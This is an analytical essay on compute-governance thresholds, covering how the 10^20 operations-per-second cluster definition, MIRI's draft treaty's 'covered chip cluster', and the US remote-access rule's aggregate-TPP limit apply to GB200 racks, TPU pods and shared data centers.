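To find the number of chips at the threshold, divide 10^20 by the speed of one chip. A GB200 chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity, so:

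10^20 ÷ (2.5 × 10^15) = 40,000 chips

That is 556 racks, rounded up. The result depends on the length of the numbers, which neither text specifies.

| Hardware needed for 10^20, without sparsity | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 chips | about 101,000 | about 51,000 | – |
| GB200 chips | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| GB200 racks | 556 | 278 | 139 |
| GB300 racks | 556 | 278 | 93 |

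At the 16-bit speeds listed in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, about 101,000 H200s or 77,000 of AMD's MI325X chips would also reach the threshold.

The choice of precision changes the number of GB200 racks needed to reach the threshold by a factor of four, and the number of GB300 racks by a factor of six. The order was even vaguer because it didn't exclude sparsity. At sparse 4-bit speeds, 70 GB200 racks would have been enough, about one-eighth of the 556 needed at 16 bits. The proposal's "without sparsity" would have narrowed this range by a factor of two but left the larger uncertainty about precision.

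The threshold for these racks is probably best measured at 8 bits, which puts it at 278 racks. The law's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's fastest format, which is 4 bits, but the maximum has to be "for AI training", and NVIDIA lists 8-bit speeds for training and 4-bit speeds for inference. At 8 bits, 300 GB200 racks would have 1.08 × 10^20 operations per second. Their owner could point out that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits, at which the racks reach only 5.4 × 10^19. If training at 4 bits became common, the threshold would fall to 139 racks with no change in the law.

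Stating the threshold in TPP would have forced the drafters to choose a bit length, because 10^20 operations per second corresponds to 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits, 800 million at 8 bits and 400 million at 4 bits. The AI Diffusion Rule limited exports to many countries to 790 million TPP each, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At 8 bits, the smallest cluster that an American company had to report would have been about as large as one country's basic allocation.

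### Single domains close to the threshold

The drafters of both texts evidently expected a cluster to consist of many machines on a network. The largest scale-up domains are approaching 10^20 without one:

| One scale-up domain | Speed as a share of 10^20 |
|---|---:|
| GB200 NVL72 | 0.36% at 8 bits |
| AMD Helios | 1.4% at 8 bits |
| Huawei Atlas 950 (planned) | 8% at 8 bits |
| Huawei Atlas 960 (planned) | 30% at 8 bits |
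| Google Ironwood pod | 42.5% at 8 bits |
| Google TPU 8t pod (announced) | 121% at 4 bits |

A single TPU 8t pod would exceed the threshold if 4-bit operations count. If only 8-bit operations count and the pod runs them at half its 4-bit speed, it would reach about 60 percent of the threshold, and two pods would exceed it.

Whether a pod above the threshold counts can depend on how "machine" is defined. If the whole pod is one machine, as it would be under the shared-memory test, its owner could argue that one machine is not "a set of machines" and that no networking connects it to anything. Even the most powerful single machine would then be exempt, while a weaker one would count once its owner connected it to a few others. If each host is a machine, the pod is a set of machines, but it counts only if the links between TPUs qualify as data center networking or the hosts have a fast enough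 ordinary network. A drafter could avoid the problem by writing "one or more machines" and counting any type of link between chips.

### What the link speed measures

A threshold of 100 or 300 Gbit/s also needs a definition of the connection whose speed one measures. The speed could be that of a port, the combined speed of all the ports belonging to one chip, or the combined speed of all the ports of one machine. In a standard GB200 rack, the choice doesn't matter, because one network port already runs at 400 Gbit/s. If the owner of 600 GB200 racks gave each chip a 200 Gbit/s port instead, the proposal could have applied or not:

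| Speed measured per | Network speed | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---:|---|
| Port or chip | 200 Gbit/s | No |
| Tray with four chips | 800 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Rack with 72 chips | 14,400 Gbit/s | Yes |

If the link speed is measured per tray or per rack, the racks would be one cluster with 1.08 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. If it is measured per port or per chip, no two racks would count as connected, and the largest possible group would be the 72 chips in one rack. The definition of a machine affects the link speed, although it had no effect on the sum.

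A similar problem arises with Google's existing hardware. Each Ironwood chip has 100 Gbit/s of network bandwidth, and each host has four chips. Three pods have a combined speed of 1.28 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Measured per host, their network runs at 400 Gbit/s, so three pods in the same data center are one cluster under either threshold. Measured per chip, it runs at exactly 100 Gbit/s, which is not "over 100", so they are three clusters, each below half of the threshold.

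The wording of both texts best fits measuring speed per machine, since the networking has to connect machines. But this favours owners of small machines, whereas measuring speed per chip treats large and small machines equally. A rack of 72 chips with only 10 Gbit/s each would meet both speed thresholds with a total of 720 Gbit/s, while a tray of four such chips would meet neither with 40 Gbit/s.

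Even a speed per chip can mean two things when part of the network is slower than the rest. In Meta's design with eight islands, each chip had a 400 Gbit/s port but only about 57 Gbit/s to the other islands. A network like this with 160,000 H100s would have a total of 1.58 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. It would count as one cluster if the definition uses the speed of each port and cable, but as eight clusters of about 2 × 10^19 each if it uses the speed that every chip can use at the same time. Counting one cluster comes closer to what the hardware can do, because developers have trained single models across islands like these.

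Neither text says whether to count one direction or both. BIS's 2022 test for chips counted both, whereas manufacturers usually quote network speeds for one. The choice affects only the slower ports:

| Port speed in each direction | Order (over 100), one way / both ways | Proposal (over 300), one way / both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | No / Yes | No / No |
| 200 Gbit/s | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
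| 400 Gbit/s | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

Since both texts give the speed in gigabits and refer to networking, the one-way convention of network engineers is the more natural reading.

Finally, the speed in these definitions could mean what the equipment supports or what its owner has enabled. An administrator can run a 400 Gbit/s port at a lower speed, or block traffic between two parts of a network without removing the cables. The 2022 test for chips included those that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, but the cluster definitions have no such words. "Theoretical maximum" describes only the computing speed, and "connected" more naturally refers to the network as it is now. An owner could therefore have taken a cluster outside the definition by changing some settings, then changed them back once reports were no longer due.

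An owner could avoid a duty that applies only above 300 Gbit/s by slowing the cluster's links from 400 to 200 Gbit/s, and this might not slow training much. In the GPT-3 example from the H100 tests, splitting the data among copies of the model takes about 0.3 seconds of network time in each eight-second step. Halving the link speed would add another 0.3 seconds, which lengthens the step by about 4 percent at most. With a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, the owner would have to reduce the speed to a quarter, which would add about a second, or 12 percent. The slowdown would be larger for models that send more data over the network. By this measure, raising the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have made the definition easier to evade.

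## Low thresholds that a single rack crosses

It takes 278 GB200 racks to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, but some proposals for international agreements set limits that a single rack would exceed. These proposals are meant to prevent certain AI systems from being built at all, so they have to control much smaller amounts of hardware than a rule that only requires reports on the largest clusters.

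### The covered chip cluster

The lowest of these limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. To prevent secret training, it would also require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared and monitored facility.

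A covered chip cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, measured in operations per second. In TPP, the limit is 16 × 15,824 = 253,184. Chips belong to the same set if any of these conditions holds:

- They are co-located.
- Their hosts share more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth in aggregate.
- Their owner has networked them to work together.

For comparison, BIS's remote-access rule begins at 12,000,000 TPP, about 47 times the limit in the draft.

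Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would then keep a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction.

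### Why 16, and why three conditions

Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by working backwards from their limits on training. They assume that 16 H100s run at 8 bits and achieve half their peak speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At this rate, a training run takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where it needs approval, and two years to reach the banned total of 10^24. Someone with fewer chips could therefore break the approval rule without anyone noticing, but would need more than two years to break the ban.

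The limit also had to be high enough to exclude hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The authors think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. The authors are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They might still lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents if 16 proved too high. They say all the numbers in the draft "should still be treated only as guesses".

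The 25 Gbit/s condition has a similar purpose. That is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so two people with powerful computers at home wouldn't form a cluster just because both are online. The definition is also meant to make it difficult to train one model across several sets of chips that are each below the limit. The third condition helps with this because it has no minimum speed.

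Chips can be co-located without being networked. Counting co-located chips together fits the concern in the paper about "breakout", in which a country or company abandons the agreement and tries to build a superintelligent system before anyone can stop it. Chips already in one building take less time to connect than chips that someone first has to collect.

Scher and colleagues consider fast memory and other chip properties less important for training than operations per second. But memory largely determines how big a model someone can run, and a limit on operations per second alone would permit some large machines for running models. For example, 52 chips with a TPP of 4,799 each, just below one of BIS's control levels, would stay under such a limit. If each chip had the GB200's 186 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold a model of more than nine terabytes.

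Together, the conditions cover some hardware that nobody uses as one machine. Suppose two university departments in different buildings each own chips equivalent to 12 H100s, and a campus network joins their computers at 100 Gbit/s. The chips count as one covered cluster of 24 H100-equivalents, even if the departments have never run a job across both sets.

### From one tray to a full rack

For racks, the draft avoids the confusion between hosts and machines. Adding up the chips gives these totals:

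| Hardware | H100-equivalents by TPP | Covered? |
|---|---:|---|
| Two eight-GPU H100 servers | 16 | No, exactly at the limit |
| One GB200 tray | 10.1 | No |
| One GB300 tray | 15.2 | No |
| Two GB200 trays | 20.2 | Yes |
| One GB200 rack | 182 | Yes |
| One GB300 rack | 273 | Yes |

If the limit applied to each host separately, a GB200 rack would count as 18 computers, each at 63 percent of the limit, and its owner could add racks indefinitely without crossing it. Even the 456 racks in NVIDIA's training comparison, equivalent to about 83,000 H100s, would not contain a covered cluster.

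The draft's wording rules this reading out in several ways. The 18 trays in a rack are in the same place, and would be even if the owner disconnected every cable. Each tray also has four 400 Gbit/s network ports, or 1,600 Gbit/s in total, which far exceeds 25 Gbit/s even if NVLink doesn't count as a network. The definition also names the GB200 NVL72 as an example of a covered cluster.

A per-host reading would miss less hardware as chips get faster. The four chips in a single Vera Rubin tray have a combined TPP of at least 560,000, more than twice the limit. Lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents would also cover GB200 trays, which have 10.1 each.

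Under the paper's assumptions about speed, a GB200 rack performs 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second. It would reach 10^22 operations in about 15 hours and the banned total of 10^24 in 64 days. DeepSeek-V3, which the paper describes as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. One rack could perform that many in a little over six months. If the aim is to stop training at that scale, there is a good case for including single racks.

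### Limits of 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second

Two other proposals express their limits in operations per second. One is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares such proposals, lists the plan's licensing threshold as 10^17 operations per second and its outright limit as 10^19, without giving a number format for either.

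Anthony Aguirre's essay for the Future of Life Institute sets its first hardware limit ten times higher. The example policy in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* applies to chips in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10^18 operations per second. These chips would need regular permission to keep working from a remote "governor", who would also receive data about their use. Manufacturers would have to build this into the chips and their software. Aguirre's outright limit for running AI is 10^20 operations per second. He doesn't specify a number format either.

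The missing format affects how much hardware each proposal covers. All the figures below exclude sparsity:

| Needed to reach the limit | 10^17 at 16 bits | 10^17 at 8 bits | 10^18 at 16 bits | 10^18 at 8 bits | 10^18 at 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight-GPU H100 servers | 13 | 7 | 127 | 64 | – |
| GB200 racks | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| GB300 racks | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A GB200 rack performs 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits, so it exceeds Miotti's limit in any of these formats. An owner of the older servers would have needed 13 to exceed it at 16 bits. Because a rack is bought as a single item, someone who remembers the limit as "about a dozen servers" could easily buy one without realising that it needs a licence.

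A single GB300 rack crosses a threshold of 10^18 operations per second at 4-bit precision, where it reaches 1.08 × 10^18, but not at 8-bit precision, where it reaches only 3.6 × 10^17. An official could defend either figure, since Aguirre's example concerns both training and running models.

The larger problem with his wording is "high-speed". If it includes the ordinary network between racks, six GB200 racks at 16 bits are a covered cluster. If it includes only scale-up links such as NVLink, each rack is a separate cluster, and none reaches 10^18 at 8 or 16 bits. A company with a thousand GB200 racks would then be outside the policy, while an Ironwood pod would exceed the limit 42 times over at 8 bits. The first reading is much closer to the essay's aim, but the policy needs to specify a minimum speed to make that reading certain. It also needs a minimum speed because a chip that needs permission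 to run in a large cluster must have some way of determining which other chips are in its cluster.

### Universities and small firms

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect many owners who have no plans to build a frontier model. A university laboratory with three H100 servers would be over the limit, as would a start-up with one rack.

Scher and colleagues reply that these owners would lose little. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous because cloud customers already use chips remotely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that people could keep using models created before the agreement, and that the draft provides for exceptions in areas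 such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

This answers the complaint about location fairly well, though a hospital with confidential records may have good reasons to keep its computers on site. It doesn't address the restrictions on what owners may do with their chips. Since a GB200 rack can perform 10^22 operations in about 15 hours, a research group that wanted to train a model over a weekend would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and could use only techniques on an approved list. That is a severe restriction for researchers whose work is trying new techniques, and it applies equally if they use the chips remotely.

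Whether the burden is reasonable depends mostly on how great one thinks the danger is. The authors argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify measures that are normally a bad idea. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that monitoring the largest data centers would contain it, has little reason to accept inspections of a university's only rack.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as a limit falls, because more people can break the rules. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these contain no large AI cluster, but inspectors would have to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents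 if nobody tries to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size.

Scher and colleagues suggest introducing the limit in stages. Countries could declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more opportunity to hide chips. Low thresholds alone are not enough to deal with hardware divided among small sites, so the draft also provides for sales monitoring, inspections and whistleblower protection.

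### Gaming computers

The draft doesn't separate AI chips from other fast processors, on the grounds that there is no clear line between them. A set of chips counts if it is above the limit and someone could configure it to train or run AI.

One gaming computer is far below the limit. Even a graphics card with a TPP of 4,800 counts as only 0.3 H100-equivalents, so a cluster would need 53 such cards to exceed the limit. The paper is right that nobody would accumulate this much hardware by keeping a few old consoles.

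But their argument concerns individuals, while the co-location condition also applies to businesses and schools. A computer shop could have 53 of these cards in stock, and a design school could have as many in a computer lab. Read literally, the draft would require both to move their hardware to a declared facility. Its authors presumably don't intend this, since they want to avoid monitoring consumer computers.

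Exempting consumer products would fix the problem but bring back the distinction between types of chip that the authors wanted to avoid. Another option is to ignore chips below a minimum TPP unless someone has networked them to work together. That would exempt the shop's stock but still count a room full of gaming cards training a single model. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis and say further research is needed to establish whether they can be used to violate an agreement.

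### Faster chips and better algorithms

As chips improve, fewer of them reach the limit:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 253,184 TPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | 15,824 | 17 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 7 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 5 |
| Vera Rubin | at least 140,000 | 2 |
| Rubin Ultra (planned for late 2027) | about 278,000 | 1 |

The last two ratings use 8-bit speeds, and the one for Rubin Ultra assumes that NVIDIA's announced figure excludes sparsity. If it does, a single chip would be a "covered chip cluster", so the conditions about co-location and networks would no longer matter for anyone who owned one.

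However, the limit is meant to track computing power, so a chip that does the work of 17 H100s should count as 17 H100s. A limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each new generation.

The reply is right about the risk but wrong about the burden. The limit was set at 16 partly because that much hardware was expensive, which protects small firms less as performance gets cheaper. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 chip costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. It has 2.53 times the TPP, so hardware equivalent to $500,000 worth of H100s would cost only about $320,000. More small firms would therefore exceed the limit each year, even if they were no more ambitious than before.

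Raising the limit to compensate would conflict with the need to lower it as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually exceed it.

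The draft's solution is to ban the research that produces these improvements, which makes the hardware limit depend on a much more controversial provision. Someone who supports the limit of 16 but rejects the research ban has to expect that the limit will either soon cover single chips or gradually stop working.

### Is any exact number arbitrary?

In its comments on a draft report for California, LawAI, a think tank on law and artificial intelligence, says that most characteristics vary continuously, so there is usually no sudden change at a "talismanic number". This applies to buying a seventeenth H100. LawAI still defends thresholds because governments use them in every other field and they help keep rules proportionate, but it says that someone has to update them as technology changes.

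Arms control agreements have used similar numerical limits. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton test would hardly have been more dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

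The hardware limits also look less arbitrary when compared with the training runs that each proposal bans. Hardware at MIRI's limit needs two years to reach the banned total of 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban at 10^27 operations for the other two proposals. At full speed, hardware at Miotti's limit of 10^17 operations per second would take 317 years to reach that total, and hardware at Aguirre's limit of 10^18 would take 32 years.

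MIRI's limit is therefore the lowest of the three but leaves the smallest margin before a banned run becomes possible. If negotiators accepted a ban at 10^27 instead of 10^24, they could exempt single racks and still have a wide margin, because a GB200 rack at half its 8-bit speed would need about 176 years to reach 10^27. The same rack would reach 10^24 in 64 days, so exempting single racks from a ban at that level would leave very little protection.

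## Adding up performance across sites and customers

The US rule on remote access to chips sets a limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. At 8 bits, this is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, slightly more than Aguirre's first limit and about one sixty-seventh of the 10^20 in the 2023 cluster definition. Those two limits are based on the hardware in a cluster, while the remote-access rule is based on customers and counts only the computing power available to companies from certain countries.

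### What needs a licence

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement depends on whether the exporter has "knowledge" that a data center provides "a significant volume of computing power" to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

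The rule can apply even if the chips stay where they are. Suppose a data center in Japan has five GB200 racks and rents four of them to a Chinese company, which gives that company 11.52 million TPP. If the operator later rents the company the fifth rack, the total rises to 14.4 million. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence, even if it wasn't involved in the original export.

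The limit also applies to the data center rather than the shipment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement that depends on whether the destination provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. On that wording, once the Japanese data center has rented out all five racks, a supplier would need a licence to send it a single eight-GPU server, even one meant for a German customer.

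### Counting to 12 million

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the chips in a group. For the limit of 12 million, the sum gives these maximums:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Most complete systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 eight-GPU servers |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks |
| Vera Rubin | at least 140,000 | 85 or fewer | 1 rack |
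| Rubin Ultra (planned) | about 278,000 | 43 | none |

The first row agrees with TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s, which The Vanguard USA repeats in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Four GB200 racks leave room for exactly three more trays, because a licence is needed only above 12 million.

The total for the four racks is the same whichever unit the operator counts:

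- 288 chips × 40,000 = 11,520,000
- 144 superchips × 80,000 = 11,520,000
- 72 trays × 160,000 = 11,520,000
- 4 racks × 2,880,000 = 11,520,000

This works only if each chip is counted once. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum of "all of the advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group, and listed equipment includes the servers that contain the chips. Taken literally, this could mean adding the TPP of a rack's 72 chips to the TPP of the rack itself, which would give 5.76 million per rack and put three racks over the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's version of the definition says "ICs or commodities" (ICs are integrated circuits). The "or" suggests counting one or the other, which would fit BIS's instructions for licence applications. The definition probably mentions both because some shipments consist of loose chips and others of complete servers.

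Running at half their 8-bit speed, 300 GB200 chips, which fit within the limit, would need 46 days to perform the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and about five months to perform 10^25. BIS says the rule keeps restricted companies from using computing power at a level suitable for training or running advanced models. A limit of 12 million slows such training but doesn't prevent it for models of DeepSeek-V3's size.

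### Which sites are linked

The sum covers one data center or several "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer paraphrases the definition as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. WilmerHale quotes the rule as saying they operate "as a unified whole".

Suppose a Chinese company rents three GB200 racks in Japan and two in Germany from the same operator. If the sites are linked, the company has access to 14.4 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. If they aren't, the 8.64 million TPP in Japan and the 5.76 million in Germany count separately, and both are within the limit.

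The descriptions of this definition contain no minimum link speed, unlike the transitive test in the 2023 order, so an operator can't avoid it by slowing a port from 400 to 200 Gbit/s. But an inspector can't tell from a datasheet whether sites should be counted together. The definition may also cover many cloud companies that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data between sites only to keep their services running when one site fails.

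Some companies build networks to run one job in several places. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) calls these "scale-across" networks. They connect buildings, campuses or whole regions when a single site lacks enough power, cooling or space. Google, for example, intends to treat an entire campus as a single system. Sites connected this way are clearly linked, unlike two sites that share only a billing system.

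The cases in between depend on small differences in wording. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster join the three activities with "and", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins them with "or".

| What connects two sites | Linked if all three activities are necessary? | Linked if one is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends each job to the less busy site, and both keep the same data | Yes | Yes |
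| Software sends each job to the less busy site, but they keep different data | Probably not | Yes |
| One site stores backup copies for the other | No | Possibly |
| Only a common billing system | No | No |

Even with "or", the backup site probably wouldn't count, because storing copies hardly makes two sites "a unified whole". Using "and" would make the rule easier to evade, since an operator could stop replicating data and still share the work between sites.

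It's also unclear whether the sites must work together or only be able to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's paraphrase refers to networks that *enable* sites to operate together, while Holland & Knight refers to sites connected by networks so that they operate as a single pooled resource. An operator with a fast line between two sites but no shared software could fall under the first description but not the second.

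Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Suppose an operator has three sites with no network between them and rents the same company four racks at each. Each site stays at 11.52 million, but the company has 34.56 million in total and could connect the racks itself over the internet. It might then train one model on all of them using low-communication training. The company's own connection could count as linking the sites, depending on how broadly BIS reads "digital" networking.

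The same difficulty arises when a broker pools capacity from several owners. If one owner contributes 8 million TPP and another 6 million, and the broker's software balances a Chinese customer's work between them, the combined total is 14 million. Neither owner exceeds the limit alone, and each may be unaware of the other. Katten lists "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the things that can trigger the licence requirement.

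### A second limit of 50 percent

A different US control can apply below 12 million TPP. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this covers a restricted company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of its total computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), many companies had believed such rentals were lawful. They had some reason to, because BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

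The limit that a single customer reaches first depends on the size of the data center. Half of 24 million TPP is 12 million, so the 50 percent limit is stricter in smaller data centers and the TPP limit is stricter in larger ones:

| GB200 racks in the data center | Total TPP | 50 percent of the total | Stricter limit for one customer |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 2.88 million | 1.44 million | 50 percent |
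| 8 | 23.04 million | 11.52 million | 50 percent |
| 9 | 25.92 million | 12.96 million | 12 million TPP |
| 100 | 288 million | 144 million | 12 million TPP |

A Chinese company that rents 37 of the 72 chips in a one-rack data center is the primary user, even though those 37 chips total only 1.48 million TPP.

Counting sites together can help an operator under this limit, but it can only hurt under the other. For example, if a Chinese company rents two of the three racks at one site, it has 67 percent of that site's computing power. If the operator also counts a second site with five racks and no restricted customers, the company's share falls to 25 percent, and its 5.76 million TPP is well within the new limit. However, the definition of linked data centers comes from the new rule, so an operator can't assume that BIS would accept it for the older one.

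### Separate customers and their customers

Suppose six unrelated Chinese companies each rent two GB200 racks at the same site. Each has access to 5.76 million TPP, and all six together have 34.56 million. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the six companies' totals are added together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule is unclear on this.

The rule's introduction supports either reading. Its summary refers to "companies" in the plural, but its more detailed description refers to "an entity". Katten evidently prefers separate totals, since it advises operators to track the computing power they allocate "per customer group". A group presumably means companies with the same parent, so three subsidiaries of one Chinese company would count together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more cautious and tells companies to find a way to measure aggregate TPP "across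 their entire customer base".

Separate totals fit the aim of keeping a restricted company from training an advanced model, because six unrelated companies are unlikely to train one model together. But a single company could rent through six others that appear unrelated. A combined total would prevent this, although one customer's new contract could then push an operator over the limit even if every customer is small. Until BIS settles the question, operators are safest keeping the combined total below 12 million. Morrison Foerster considers the aggregation method one of the main issues for companies to raise in comments on the rule.

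According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it. This makes it hard to say how much computing power counts. A French company might rent ten GB200 racks, with a total of 28.8 million TPP, to run a chatbot, and a Beijing firm might account for 1 percent of its use. If the racks count in proportion to use, the operator provides 288,000 TPP for the Beijing firm. If they count in full because any of them may answer the firm's questions, the operator provides 28.8 million and needs a licence. The proportional reading seems more sensible for a chatbot with many users, but if the French company trained a model for the Beijing firm on all ten racks, the full amount should count.

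Another uncertainty concerns *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The licence requirement doesn't apply to them if the supplier sends BIS a report, which according to Katten includes the aggregate TPP provided. Suppose a Chinese retailer uses one GB200 rack only for recommendations and four others to train a language model. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as covering computing power that serves only recommender systems, so only the four training racks would count, at 11.52 million TPP. WilmerHale describes it as covering data centers that provide computing power only for such a system. On that reading, the retailer's operator would lose the exemption because of the training racks, and all five racks would count.

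### Part of a rack or part of a day

A customer who rents eight of the 72 chips in a rack has access to 320,000 TPP. Counting the whole rack would give 2.88 million, nine times as much, by including the 64 chips the customer can't use. Since the rule concerns access, the rented chips are the better measure, just as the rented partition is a better measure than the rack for rules that count machines.

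Part-time access is harder because TPP is a speed and has no time in it. Consider two Chinese companies that rent GB200 racks for a 30-day month:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Racks | 4 | 10 |
| Days of use | 30 | 1 |
| Highest TPP at any moment | 11.52 million | 28.8 million |
| Average TPP over the month | 11.52 million | 0.96 million |
| Rack-days of work | 120 | 10 |

If the limit applies to the highest TPP available at one time, Company B exceeds it and Company A doesn't, although A can do 12 times as much work. An average would rank them correctly, but BIS would have to choose a period, and over a single day Company B's average is still 28.8 million. The limit, as the law firms describe it, includes no such period, so the highest TPP is the more natural reading.

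The total also depends on whether one adds up customers or chips. If five Chinese companies take turns using the same four racks, adding the most that each company uses at any time gives 57.6 million TPP, but the racks can never provide more than 11.52 million. Aggregate TPP is a sum over the chips in a group, which supports counting each chip once, however many restricted customers use it.

A shared pool poses the opposite problem. A cloud company with 100 racks may let a customer use up to 144 chips at a time but assign them wherever there is room. Over a month, the customer's jobs could run on nearly all 7,200 chips. Only 144 are available to the customer at once, so 5.76 million TPP describes the customer's access much better than 288 million. The company would have to show that its software enforces the maximum, and its billing records could help.

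Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recommends that companies document their methodology. This is good advice because an operator could defend several of these methods but would have trouble justifying a different one for each customer.

### "Significant volume" and the February deadline

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

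The rule doesn't expressly define "significant volume" for this purpose. Jones Day applies the deadline to operators above 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale says BIS appears to mean the same number. This is the most plausible reading, because if the phrase also covered smaller amounts, a data center that had rented two racks to a Chinese company since 2025 might need a licence for 5.76 million TPP, while a competitor that signed an identical contract in December 2026 would not.

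Operators can't tell from the number alone whether they have to meet the deadline. An operator with six Chinese customers at 5.76 million TPP each still has to decide whether to add those figures together. It may also be unsure what the licence would permit because, according to WilmerHale, the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift for a data center.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule grouped chips

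The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also used TPP, but its exception for small orders counted it by calendar year. Each recipient could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, enough for nine GB200 racks. Mondaq notes that the exception didn't limit the number of shipments. To prevent a buyer from placing many small orders with different sellers, the Bureau of Industry and Security required recipients to state the "cumulative TPP" they had already received. Because the count restarted every January, a recipient could have collected 27 racks in three years. The new rule's limit of 12 million TPP never resets. A restricted company with access to four GB200 racks this year can't add four more next year unless the operator gets a licence.

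For larger orders, many countries had a national allocation of 790 million TPP, which equals 274 GB200 racks. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its allocation. It would therefore have added up performance across the whole country, so two unrelated companies there would have competed for the same total.

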